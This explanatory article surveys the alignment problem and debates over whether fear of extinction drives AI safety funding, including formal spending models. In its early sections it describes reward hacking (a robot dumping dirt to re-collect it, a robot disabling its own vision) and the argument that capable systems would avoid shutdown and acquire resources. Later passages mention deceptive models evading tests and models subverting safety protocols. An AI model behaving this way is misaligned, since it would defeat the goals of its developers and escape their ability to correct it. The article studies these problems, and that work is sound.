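# The alignment problem as a research agenda, and whether fear of extinction directs investment into AI safety

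## How the alignment problem became a research agenda

The alignment problem is the difficulty of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue the goals its developers or users intend, especially when the system is more capable than the people responsible for it. Since the mid-2010s, people who think advanced AI could end humanity have funded, staffed and led much of the research on this problem. Some of them also run companies that build the most capable systems, so observers disagree about whether fear of extinction moves money and labour into alignment, whether the companies that express this fear are sincere, and whether the fear changes the speed or direction of AI development.

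*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) illustrates the problem with a robot vacuum cleaner, an example from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The designer asks the robot to clean up as much dirt as possible, but the robot can also empty its dirt container. It therefore scores best by repeatedly dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. This happens without any bug in the software, because the designer specified the amount of dirt collected rather than the clean floor they wanted.

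Alignment research is meant to close that gap, while capability research is meant to make AI systems able to do more. A single experiment can serve both purposes. AI safety is the wider field of preventing harm from AI, including harm unrelated to a system's goals, such as harm caused by an attacker who takes control of it.

The term existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorted dangers by how many people they reach and how badly they hurt each one, and kept the term for dangers that are both global and terminal. If one occurred, it would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons doesn't qualify, because humanity could recover. A permanent end to human progress does, even if people survive it. According to *Problems with Defining an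 Existential Risk*, a commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the literature more often uses the term to mean extinction alone. Two people who give different odds of existential catastrophe may therefore be defining it differently.

### The argument from extinction to research

The case for working on alignment in order to prevent extinction has four steps:

1. People may build AI systems that outperform humans at most intellectual tasks.
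2. Such a system may pursue goals that its developers did not intend.
3. Once it is running, they may be unable to correct the error.
4. Someone therefore has to solve the problem before building the system.

Russell and colleagues claimed very little about whether machines that outperform people will exist. They observed that few researchers would confidently call the probability negligible, and recalled that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction. They wrote that even a small probability justifies research, just as a small probability of fire justifies home insurance. The comparison supports modest spending on research but doesn't help determine the amount, because insurers set premiums using records of past fires, and nobody has such records for machines that outperform people.

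In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses the orthogonality thesis to explain why a very intelligent system might have the wrong goals. The thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. Intelligence alone would then not lead a machine to adopt human values. The thesis is a claim about what is possible. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a commentary on the book, stresses that Bostrom supposes a superintelligent system *could* have stable and overwhelming final goals, which leaves open whether developers will build one with such goals.

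The argument that this is likely, and not merely possible, depends on how hard it is to state what people want. Russell and colleagues give the example of capturing an entire body of law in a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes by how good they are, which nobody can write. Even a literal rendering of the law would be inadequate, because legislators write for people who already share their background values. Rewarding a system for good behaviour can also fail, because a capable enough system may find ways to control the reward signal directly.

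The oldest reason to think the error might be impossible to correct is speed. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, pointed out that a machine can act faster than people can understand what it is doing, so they don't know when to turn it off until it is too late. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro and Bostrom later added a reason that does not depend on speed. A system that has been switched off cannot finish its task, so a system that selects whatever actions best complete its task will tend to avoid being switched off, whatever the task is. For similar reasons, it will tend to acquire resources. It needs no malice or survival instinct to do either. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lacks this tendency and so accepts shutdown or modification.

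Bostrom observed that people learned to manage fires, epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, but could not learn from an error that ended humanity. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, concluded that "we should prioritize early research into aligning future AI systems with our interests" (quoted in Harding and Kirk-Giannini, *What Is AI Safety?*, 2025).

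Ordinary engineering may be enough if misaligned goals appear in weak systems and developers repair them as capabilities grow, but not if the goals appear only in systems too capable to correct. Accepting all four steps still leaves a choice, because doing the research "before building the system" could equally mean doing the research sooner or building later. A panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence convened in 2008–09 was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, though its members agreed that more research on understanding complex systems would be valuable.

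### From a warning to a list of problems

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), reported that existing checkers programs could learn from their own games and beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. He then imagined a machine that learned to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while the nation was destroyed. His plainest example was a bottle factory set to maximise output, whose unsold stock bankrupts the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that people who use machines they cannot interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire", but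 he offered no method for making sure.

Institutions devoted to the worry appeared in the 2000s. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, which had turned to the dangers of AI by 2005 and later became MIRI. According to Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, in part to study existential risks. AI was then one of many such risks. In his 2002 ranking of sudden extinction scenarios, Bostrom had put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity might be living. His single paragraph on it describes a machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculator to solve it. In 2014 he published a book on the subject. From 2013, MIRI concentrated on the mathematics of how an ideal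 agent should reason and decide.

In January 2015 these writers met the people building AI at a conference in Puerto Rico. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists all three founders of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought, on the organising committee, and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, among the backers. Extinction took up a small part of the conference. The sessions covered jobs, law and the arrival of human-level AI, and one afternoon was spent on the question "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with Bostrom and Elon Musk among the speakers and Yudkowsky on the panel.

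An open letter followed on 11 January. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers were among the first to sign, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The total has since passed 11,000. The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), asks for research to make AI systems "do what we want them to do". It mentions "pitfalls" but not extinction, so a signature is good evidence that someone supported the research, but not that they feared human extinction.

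The article by Russell and colleagues, which shares the letter's title, grouped the priorities under four headings. Verification concerns whether the designers built the system correctly, validity whether they built the right system, security whether outsiders can interfere with it, and control whether people can still fix it if it was built wrong. The difference between verification and validity matters most for alignment. A proof about an AI system takes the form "if the environment satisfies assumption φ, the behaviour satisfies requirement ψ". Even if the proof is sound, the system can do harm because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong requirement, as with the vacuum cleaner. Russell and colleagues applied all four headings first to near-term systems such as self-driving cars and then to machines with very general abilities. An expert in software verification could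 work on these problems without holding any view on extinction.

The list that machine-learning researchers took up came in June 2016, from Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and two of them, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had been in Puerto Rico. They described five problems through an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

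- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean.
- Reward hacking: a robot that earns reward for seeing no mess disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should bin a sweet wrapper and keep a stray phone, but people cannot answer a question about every object.
- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
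- Distributional shift: habits that were harmless in an office are dangerous on a factory floor.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" turns a worry about side effects into a research task. A designer could penalise an office robot for knocking over a vase, but there are too many kinds of vase to list. The designer could instead penalise all change, measured as the distance d(s, s₀) between the room's present and initial states, but the robot would then resist every change, including those made by other people. A third option is to compare the future under the robot's plan with the future in which it does nothing. This fails when doing nothing is itself harmful, as when the robot would drop a heavy box. The designer could also penalise influence, using an information-theoretic measure of how precisely the robot's actions determine what happens next. On that measure, a button that cuts power to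 a million homes counts as a single bit, because the robot can only press it or leave it alone. None of these proposals solves the problem, but researchers can test how each one fails.

Amodei and colleagues also changed the justification for the research. Public discussion had focused on superintelligence, but they argued that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents" and that doing so could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. From then on, the same experiment could appeal both to someone afraid of extinction and to someone who wanted a robot that did not break things, so a paper's topic alone no longer showed why someone had funded it.

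*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) soon turned several of the problems into small simulated environments and tested two standard learning algorithms in them. Both algorithms learned to collect the visible reward well but failed where that reward left out part of what the designer wanted. In one environment, described in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), the agent has to reach its destination without making changes to its surroundings that it cannot undo.

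These were still tests of agents with hand-written objectives. By about 2020 many researchers expected the most capable AI to come from large neural networks, particularly language models trained on enormous quantities of text. Developers don't write a goal such as "clean the floor" into these models, or the rules for turning a question into an answer. Alignment researchers therefore moved from theories of ideal agents to experiments on existing models. In 2024 MIRI, the main organization pursuing the older mathematical approach, shifted its main focus from technical research to communications and policy.

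### The work today

Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe the four lines of work that now dominate technical alignment research. In training from feedback, people judge a model's outputs and developers adjust the model towards the outputs those people prefer. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has become routine in commercial products. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to supervise models on work that the supervisor cannot check directly, for example by having one copy of a model challenge another copy's answer while a person judges the exchange. Interpretability researchers trace the computations inside a model, partly because a deceptive model might pass every behavioural test. Evaluations measure what a model can do and how it behaves, including whether it will give instructions for making dangerous chemicals.

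Much of this work happens at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR work on controlling and evaluating models. Russell has led a centre at the University of California, Berkeley, since 2016. Governments have joined more recently, through bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both were called AI Safety Institutes until 2025.

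### What counts as AI safety

Researchers have never agreed on what "AI safety" covers. On the broad view, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend, it includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whether the harm is a biased hiring program or the end of civilisation. On the narrow view, the field is about catastrophic risks from future systems. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* takes the narrow view, defining AI safety by the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence. It then lists the field's problems as the five from Amodei and colleagues, who had used "AI safety" for accidents in machine learning generally, so the field's best-known list of problems fits either definition.

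Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the choice has practical consequences, because how a field is defined influences which projects get priority and which experts policymakers consult. If AI safety means only preventing catastrophe, policymakers may not consult specialists in discrimination or privacy. Critics charge that the pair's own definition covers everything, but they reply that it leaves out research on whether an AI system's power is legitimate, on justice for people already harmed, and on how AI might help people flourish. The argument from extinction, as far as it is sound, gives the narrow view some support. If one kind of failure allows no second attempt, there is a reason to protect work on it from competition with work on every other harm.

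Policy documents use both meanings of AI safety. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) contrasts the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. Safety in the Blueprint includes audits and protection from discrimination, while SB 1047 dealt with mass casualties and severe financial damage. A model could meet one document's standards without meeting the other's. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, argued for the broad meaning at the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023. She described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs and asked, "is that not existential for her?" Wang calls AI safety a boundary object, a term that lets different communities cooperate without agreeing on what it means.

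Because the term "safety" is used loosely, spending on it is hard to interpret. A company's reported figure may combine the cost of hate speech filters with the cost of research on models that resist shutdown, and only the shutdown research bears directly on fear of extinction.

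## Five accounts of what the concern does, and what each predicts

Observers explain the same safety budgets and public warnings in five main ways. On the field-building account, sincere fear of extinction created a research field that would otherwise be tiny. On the acceleration account, the fear is equally sincere but sped up development of the technology people feared. On the self-interest account, the warnings are advertising, an appeal to investors or a bid for favourable laws. On the competition account, executives may well believe what they say, but markets and owners determine what their companies do. On the diversion account, talk of extinction takes money and attention away from people whom AI already harms.

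### The field-building account

Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025, makes the fullest case for this account in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). Its staff found the theoretical argument for catastrophic risk convincing well before they had much empirical evidence, and the organisation has made grants based on that argument for nearly a decade.

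The case rests on neglectedness, or how little money or labour a problem receives relative to its importance. Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropists spent about 20 times as much on climate mitigation in 2023 as on AI safety and security in 2024. In a field that small, one worried donor can decide whether a research group exists. Epoch AI, for example, publishes data on the processing power behind AI models. Companies have little commercial reason to produce this data. Redwood Research works on safety protocols that should hold even if a model tries to subvert them, and the UK's AI Security Institute now does similar work. Coefficient Giving also pays for training. MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security.

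Open Philanthropy staff wrote in *A Call for AI Safety Research*, a 2025 invitation to apply for grants, that they had seen many researchers switch into AI safety over the previous few years. In lukeprog's quick takes, Luke Muehlhauser, who also works there, credits most concrete progress to dozens of people who worked out of public view for years, many of whom had read about AI risk long before. His examples of that progress include export controls on chips and AI companies' own policies on when a model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards.

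All this evidence comes from a funder, and the 2025 article is an appeal for more donors. It shows what the money paid for, but not what would have happened without it. Some MATS alumni might have found their way into the field anyway. Coefficient Giving also admits that although it believed better AI models had made technical safety research more worthwhile, it was slow to direct money there. The field-building account is most plausible for the early years, before governments and companies began paying for alignment research.

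### The acceleration account

To persuade people that AI could end humanity, one first has to convince them that very powerful AI is possible, and perhaps near. An engineer or investor who accepts this may decide to build it, for profit or to get there before somebody less careful. A company founded for safety then becomes another competitor, and its rivals speed up. Safety research can also speed up this competition when it makes models more useful, as critics say of RLHF.

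Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave this account some support in February 2023. He wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning about AI, had got many people interested in building artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can). Altman also wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind find funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

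Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies algorithmic bias, watched the same change from outside. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation, she recalls an acquaintance returning from a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. The acquaintance told her that even a minuscule chance of a hostile superintelligence outweighed everything else, because so many people might live in the future. Most AI researchers laughed at such ideas then. Gebru says that the people who hold them have since been "at the forefront of all of the funding", and that Anthropic received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruism.

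Gebru was talking with the philosopher Émile Torres, who once belonged to the movement. Torres thinks its optimists and pessimists want much the same future, with digital minds, settlements in space and radically enhanced people, and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. If Torres is right, a pessimist who comes to think the danger is smaller, or more manageable if they build AGI themselves, already has a reason to build it.

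People who fear extinction make the same complaint. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a review of an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei in effect commits himself to racing on the grounds that others will go ahead regardless. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express that AI companies' work "could kill us all" and called for an immediate, indefinite and international moratorium on more powerful AI. Krueger's fear leads him to oppose the companies, so fear of extinction produces acceleration only when combined with the belief that somebody will build the technology anyway.

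Governments may respond as founders do. Wang argues that stories of existential risk amplify American anxiety about China "winning" the AI race, even though the resulting tension may increase the danger as much as reduce it.

Amodei's reason for continuing is also the best objection to the acceleration account. If Google and others would have built equally capable models at the same time anyway, the worried founders changed who leads the industry but not when those models arrived. If the founders made them arrive sooner, the alignment research they funded has to be worth more than the time everyone else lost.

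### The self-interest account

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its product and objects only that the result is terrible. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects it with the writer Cory Doctorow's example of Mark Zuckerberg, who encourages investors to believe that Meta's advertising technology is astonishingly good at making people buy things. A critic who warns of a "mind-control ray" helps him do it. Presenters on Vice's *Cyber*, a podcast that interviewed Vinsel, put the fear of AGI in the same category. Vinsel is mainly criticising the critics, and his point holds even if the companies are sincere.

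Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and the sociologist Alex Hanna direct the charge at the companies. In 2023 hundreds of industry leaders signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war and pandemics. Bender and Hanna's Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, calls this kind of warning posturing. It says that corporate laboratories support the posturing with pseudoscientific reports, and that it misdirects regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Their book *The AI Con*, as summarised in Horgan's *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, adds that stories about doom benefit the companies by implying that the machines have extraordinary powers and that the public must trust their makers to control them. Bender thinks investors are an important audience. UW Tech Policy Lab's *Science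 fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) quotes her as saying that what companies mean by "AI" is "venture capitalists, please give us money".

System cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's training and failures, are a common example. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), they resemble the side-effect warnings that drug companies must publish, except that AI companies publish them voluntarily. The card for OpenAI's GPT-4 gave an alarming account of what the model did but left out the human prompts and interventions that had helped it do so. Commentators repeated the account, which gave OpenAI valuable free publicity. The computer scientist Cal Newport calls such behaviour by AI companies "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he argues that companies choose to issue these warnings, since they could sell useful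 products without suggesting that they were endangering humanity.

Another version of the account concerns regulatory capture, in which firms shape regulation to serve themselves. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay saying that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*) and comparing AI to "a real and mysterious creature" (404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, had made a similar charge in 2023 against large companies that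 would rather not compete with freely available models. Sacks's own motives are open to the same question, because he is a venture capitalist and venture capitalists gain when startups face fewer rules.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). In August 2026, Amodei answered a broader complaint about his company's messaging. He said the fairest criticism of AI companies is that they have not yet delivered the benefits they promised (quoted in Willison 2026).

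The two versions need different evidence. Bender and Hanna's depends partly on the models being weak, and in early 2024 they compared systems such as ChatGPT to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give stock answers to any question. The Indian Express points out that current systems write and run code, coordinate with other agents and increasingly contribute to AI research, which makes it harder to dismiss every alarming report as hype. Sacks's charge doesn't depend on what the models can do, because a company could exploit a danger even if it was real.

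Some proponents of the account also make it hard to test. In June 2026 Anthropic said that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development so that society and alignment research could catch up. A column from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes this and treats the industry's promotion of fear and doubt as a way to manufacture public trust. If frightening people and offering to slow down both count as marketing, no public statement could count against the account, so evidence has to come from what companies do, or from what their leaders write when they don't expect the public to read it.

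### The competition account

Companies that warn of catastrophe face the question in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), "Then why are you racing to build it?" According to the competition account, their warnings can be sincere even as they keep building, because a company that stops alone loses customers, staff and investors to companies that continue, and the technology arrives anyway.

Employees of AI companies said something similar in a letter published in July 2026. They warned that capabilities might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) credits the signatories with recognising that competition discourages individual firms from slowing down, and that any limit on releases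 would therefore require collective action across countries, including China.

Dave Karpf gives the best-developed version in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a response to a September 2026 essay in which Amodei called for slower AI development. Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside every frontier developer, common commitments among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with China. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine and agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But he thinks the concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei is not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

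Karpf's argument about evaluators shows why he cares more about power than motive. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires bank supervisors and backs them with the threat of large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earn similar salaries, the money will come from people deeply invested in the company. If they earn a fifth as much for the same work at the next desk, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. Karpf expects the arrangement to end up like Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited before both collapsed. The argument's main strength is that it does not depend on whether Amodei is sincere. Karpf's remark about the share sale is weaker, because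 an executive who honestly believed that the most careful company had to stay ahead would also want to raise money.

According to The Indian Express, Zuckerberg argues that AI companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe, and he opposes an industry-wide slowdown. He has a point about failures that drive away customers, but the incentive is much weaker for a danger that falls mostly on people who never bought the product, or one that a company expects to appear only after its rivals have caught up.

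### The diversion account

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Gebru and Bender, with Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They objected that the letter addressed imagined "powerful digital minds" and none of the harms already under way: companies exploiting workers and taking data without consent, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also thought describing software as a mind shifts responsibility away from the people who built it.

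Gebru and Torres developed the argument in "The TESCREAL Bundle". The acronym covers seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism (the wish to enhance people radically through technology), effective altruism, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. On DAIR's page about the paper, they trace the drive to build AGI to Anglo-American eugenics and say that AGI's builders use the language of safety "to evade accountability". According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, they also have a more practical objection. Engineers make a product safe by defining its intended use and testing it under those conditions. Nobody can do that for a system that is supposed to do everything, so Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems with well-defined uses instead.

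Even if the historical claim is correct, it can't show whether an advanced system would be dangerous. The engineering objection is more fundamental, because it implies that alignment research cannot make a general-purpose system safe in the ordinary sense. Someone who accepts this objection could still want alignment research as long as companies sell such systems anyway.

Diversion also requires that the attention or money would otherwise have gone to present harms. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) cites $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to alignment-focused safety research, and argues that treating superintelligence as destiny puts it above democratic governance, the environment and corporate accountability. But a donor who fears extinction might otherwise have given to pandemic prevention, in which case the donation took nothing from work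 on discrimination. Attention may be a more serious problem than money. The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* relays a 2024 complaint from Vinsel that academics who publicly condemn technological injustice often study the latest hyped invention instead of the technologies hurting people now.

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, sees the same thing happening to lawmakers. He recalls how cigarette companies responded to evidence of harm in the 1950s by asking for more research, and he thinks AI executives avoid scrutiny of current harms by pointing to a worse one in the future. Official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 did not include societal collapse among the risks of AI. By September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was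 repeating the extinction warning and praising voluntary rules, and months later she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. The timing fits his explanation, but ChatGPT had appeared in late 2022, and politicians may have changed their minds after seeing what it could do. The two agendas also overlap in places, since the DAIR statement endorsed some of the pause letter's requests, including watermarks to identify synthetic media. Experiments can test more directly whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about present harms.

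### How several accounts can be true together

An executive can believe that AI might end humanity and also get rich by building it. A company can hire its first safety researchers because its founders are frightened and keep them because customers like reliable products. A grant can train a talented alignment researcher whom a frontier developer hires two years later.

Research funded for insincere reasons can also be useful. If a company funds interpretability research purely for publicity, other researchers can still check and use the findings. A sincere founder can also do harm by starting a race.

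People who disagree about motive sometimes agree about the result. Sacks thinks Anthropic spreads fear to obtain favourable rules. Karpf thinks Amodei means what he says, yet finds that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. They disagree about the remedy, since Sacks objects to state regulation and Karpf wants the government to enforce more of it. Kayser-Bril observes that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 kept to it, and suspects that they had another purpose. The competition account predicts the same behaviour from executives who were entirely serious, because a company that paused alone would have fallen behind.

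Motive still matters for predicting what a company will do when safety and profit conflict. When the same actions serve both, a sincere company and a cynical one may look identical.

### When spending reveals a motive

A costly signal is an act that shows a motive because someone without that motive would not find it worthwhile. Economists use the idea to explain why employers value degrees. If able people find a degree easier to earn, a degree is evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing useful.

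For a safety measure, let c be what it costs the company and b what it brings back in sales, recruits, avoided lawsuits or favourable laws. Let v be the value that the company's leaders place on reducing the danger for its own sake. A company that cares only about profit adopts the measure when b > c. A company that also cares about the danger adopts it when b + v > c. The measure separates the two companies only when

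b < c < b + v.

Suppose a research programme costs $50 million. If it makes a product safer and so brings in $60 million, a company that seeks only profit and one that also fears extinction will both fund it, so the decision doesn't reveal either company's motives. If it brings in only $10 million, the profit-seeking company will refuse, and the other will fund it if its leaders value the reduced danger at more than $40 million. A large safety budget is therefore weak evidence of sincerity if the same work makes a chatbot more pleasant to use or protects the company in court. Work that no customer will notice is better evidence, and so is a delay that loses sales to a rival.

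Outsiders can rarely measure b. Clark's essay lost Anthropic some goodwill in the White House, which looks like a real sacrifice. On Sacks's theory it was an investment, because stricter state laws would hurt smaller rivals more than Anthropic. A reputation for caution may also help a company win business from governments or hospitals years later.

A missing signal is even harder to interpret. Under strong competition, c can exceed b + v even for badly frightened leaders, for instance if they would lose their best customers by delaying a few months. Their failure to delay would then show how much pressure they were under, or how much danger they were willing to accept, but not that they had lied.

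### What each account predicts

The accounts make different predictions about five kinds of record. Private letters are the best test of insincerity, because their writers had less reason to perform for the public. They are weak evidence about diversion, which could happen whatever anyone intended. Grants from donors with no stake in an AI company are almost no help in judging whether executives are sincere. To test acceleration, researchers also need to estimate how fast AI would have advanced without the worried founders, which none of these records shows directly.

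| Account | Grants | Company resources | Private letters | Delays | Lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field-building | Worried donors fund alignment early, when few others will | Companies pay for safety work with no product use | Leaders express the same fear in private as in public | Companies hold back dangerous models even at a loss | Companies support strict rules that also bind themselves |
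| Acceleration | Some grant recipients go on to found or join frontier developers | Safety work improves products, and capability budgets grow faster | Founders cite fear of a less careful rival as a reason to build | Delays are rare, and new safety-minded companies make rivals hurry | Companies ask for help in staying ahead of rivals or China |
| Self-interest | Company grants follow publicity; no clear prediction for independent donors | Safety spending stops where the commercial return stops | Leaders privately doubt the danger or discuss its marketing value | Delays attract attention and cost little revenue | Companies seek rules that burden smaller rivals and open models |
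| Competition | Grants support outside research but hardly affect what companies release | Safety's share shrinks when rivals catch up or investors press for growth | Real fear appears beside worry about rivals and money | Companies delay when they have a lead or when rivals delay too | Companies want limits on everyone and resist limits on themselves alone |
| Diversion | Alignment grants grow at the expense of work on present harms | Alignment teams grow while teams working on bias or labour shrink | No clear prediction | Companies delay over possible catastrophes, seldom over discrimination | Lawmakers turn from documented harms to future ones |

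## What formal models say about safety spending and the pace of development

How much a frightened donor or company should spend on alignment depends on what the money buys and how others respond. Economists and philosophers have built small mathematical models of both. Most of the inputs are guesses, so the models can't establish which of the five accounts is right, but they show what would have to be true for more safety spending to make people safer.

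### The funder's calculation

Effective altruists compare causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. In the version that the careers charity 80,000 Hours popularised, each term is a rate:

- Importance: how much good it does to solve 1% of the problem.
- Tractability: what percentage of the problem a 1% increase in resources solves.
- Neglectedness: what percentage increase in resources one more dollar provides.

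Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness cancels the percentages and leaves the good that one more dollar does. Fear of extinction raises a donor's estimate of importance, since a donor who thinks AI could kill everyone puts an enormous value on solving even 1% of the problem. Neglectedness depends on the size of the field. An extra $1 million enlarges a $40 million field by 2.5% and a $400 million field by 0.25%.

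Suppose the reduction in risk, R, grows with the logarithm of total spending x, so that R = k ln x for some constant k. Every doubling of spending then adds the same amount, k ln 2. Going from $40 million to $80 million reduces risk as much as going from $400 million to $800 million, but costs a tenth as much. One more dollar reduces risk by about k/x, so it does a tenth as much when the field spends $400 million as when it spends $40 million. A donor may still be right to give that dollar if alignment is more than ten times as important as the next cause on the donor's list.

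Logarithmic returns are a conventional assumption, not an empirical finding. The assumption fails near zero spending, where it makes the first dollar infinitely valuable. A very young field may also have increasing returns at first, because a second research group can check the first group's work. The answer also depends on whose spending x includes. If it includes frontier developers' own spending on safety, alignment is less neglected than it appears from grant totals alone.

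### How much a whole society should spend

The funder's calculation ranks causes but doesn't set a target for spending. The Stanford economist Charles Jones looks for one in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), starting from Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high.

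In his model, one representative person divides an income between consumption, c, and reducing the risk from AI, x. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI either kills everyone, with probability δ(x), or never threatens them again. The person cares only about their own life, and AI arrives whatever they spend. They should keep spending until the last dollar of lost consumption hurts as much as the extra safety helps:

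u′(c) = −δ′(x) β V

Here u′(c) is the value of a little more consumption now, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. If s is the share of income that goes on reducing risk, the condition becomes

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v,

where η is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and v is the value of the person's remaining life in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, which is roughly 180 years of average consumption. With a 1% risk and η = 0.01, a figure that Jones regards as cautious, the best share is about 1.8% of income.

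His full calibration gives a much larger optimum, 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from an assumed 1% without spending to 0.67%. It assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Most of the increase in optimal spending comes from using a value of 0.275 instead of 0.01 for η, which nobody has measured.

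The optimum also depends considerably on the other inputs. Halving the initial risk lowers it to 8.3%, and it falls to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. It also falls below the baseline if spending is either less or more effective. It is 7.2% if a year's GDP would remove 20% of the removable risk, because the spending achieves too little to justify more, and 12.5% if a year's GDP would remove 80%, because less money is needed. Caring about one future generation as large as the present one raises the optimum to 29.5%.

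Sometimes the best amount is nothing. Jones shows that this happens roughly when

ξ × T × W < 1,

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years before the danger arrives, and W is what people would pay to avoid the removable risk, in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. A risk of 0.1% instead of 1% would give 0.3, and the person should spend nothing.

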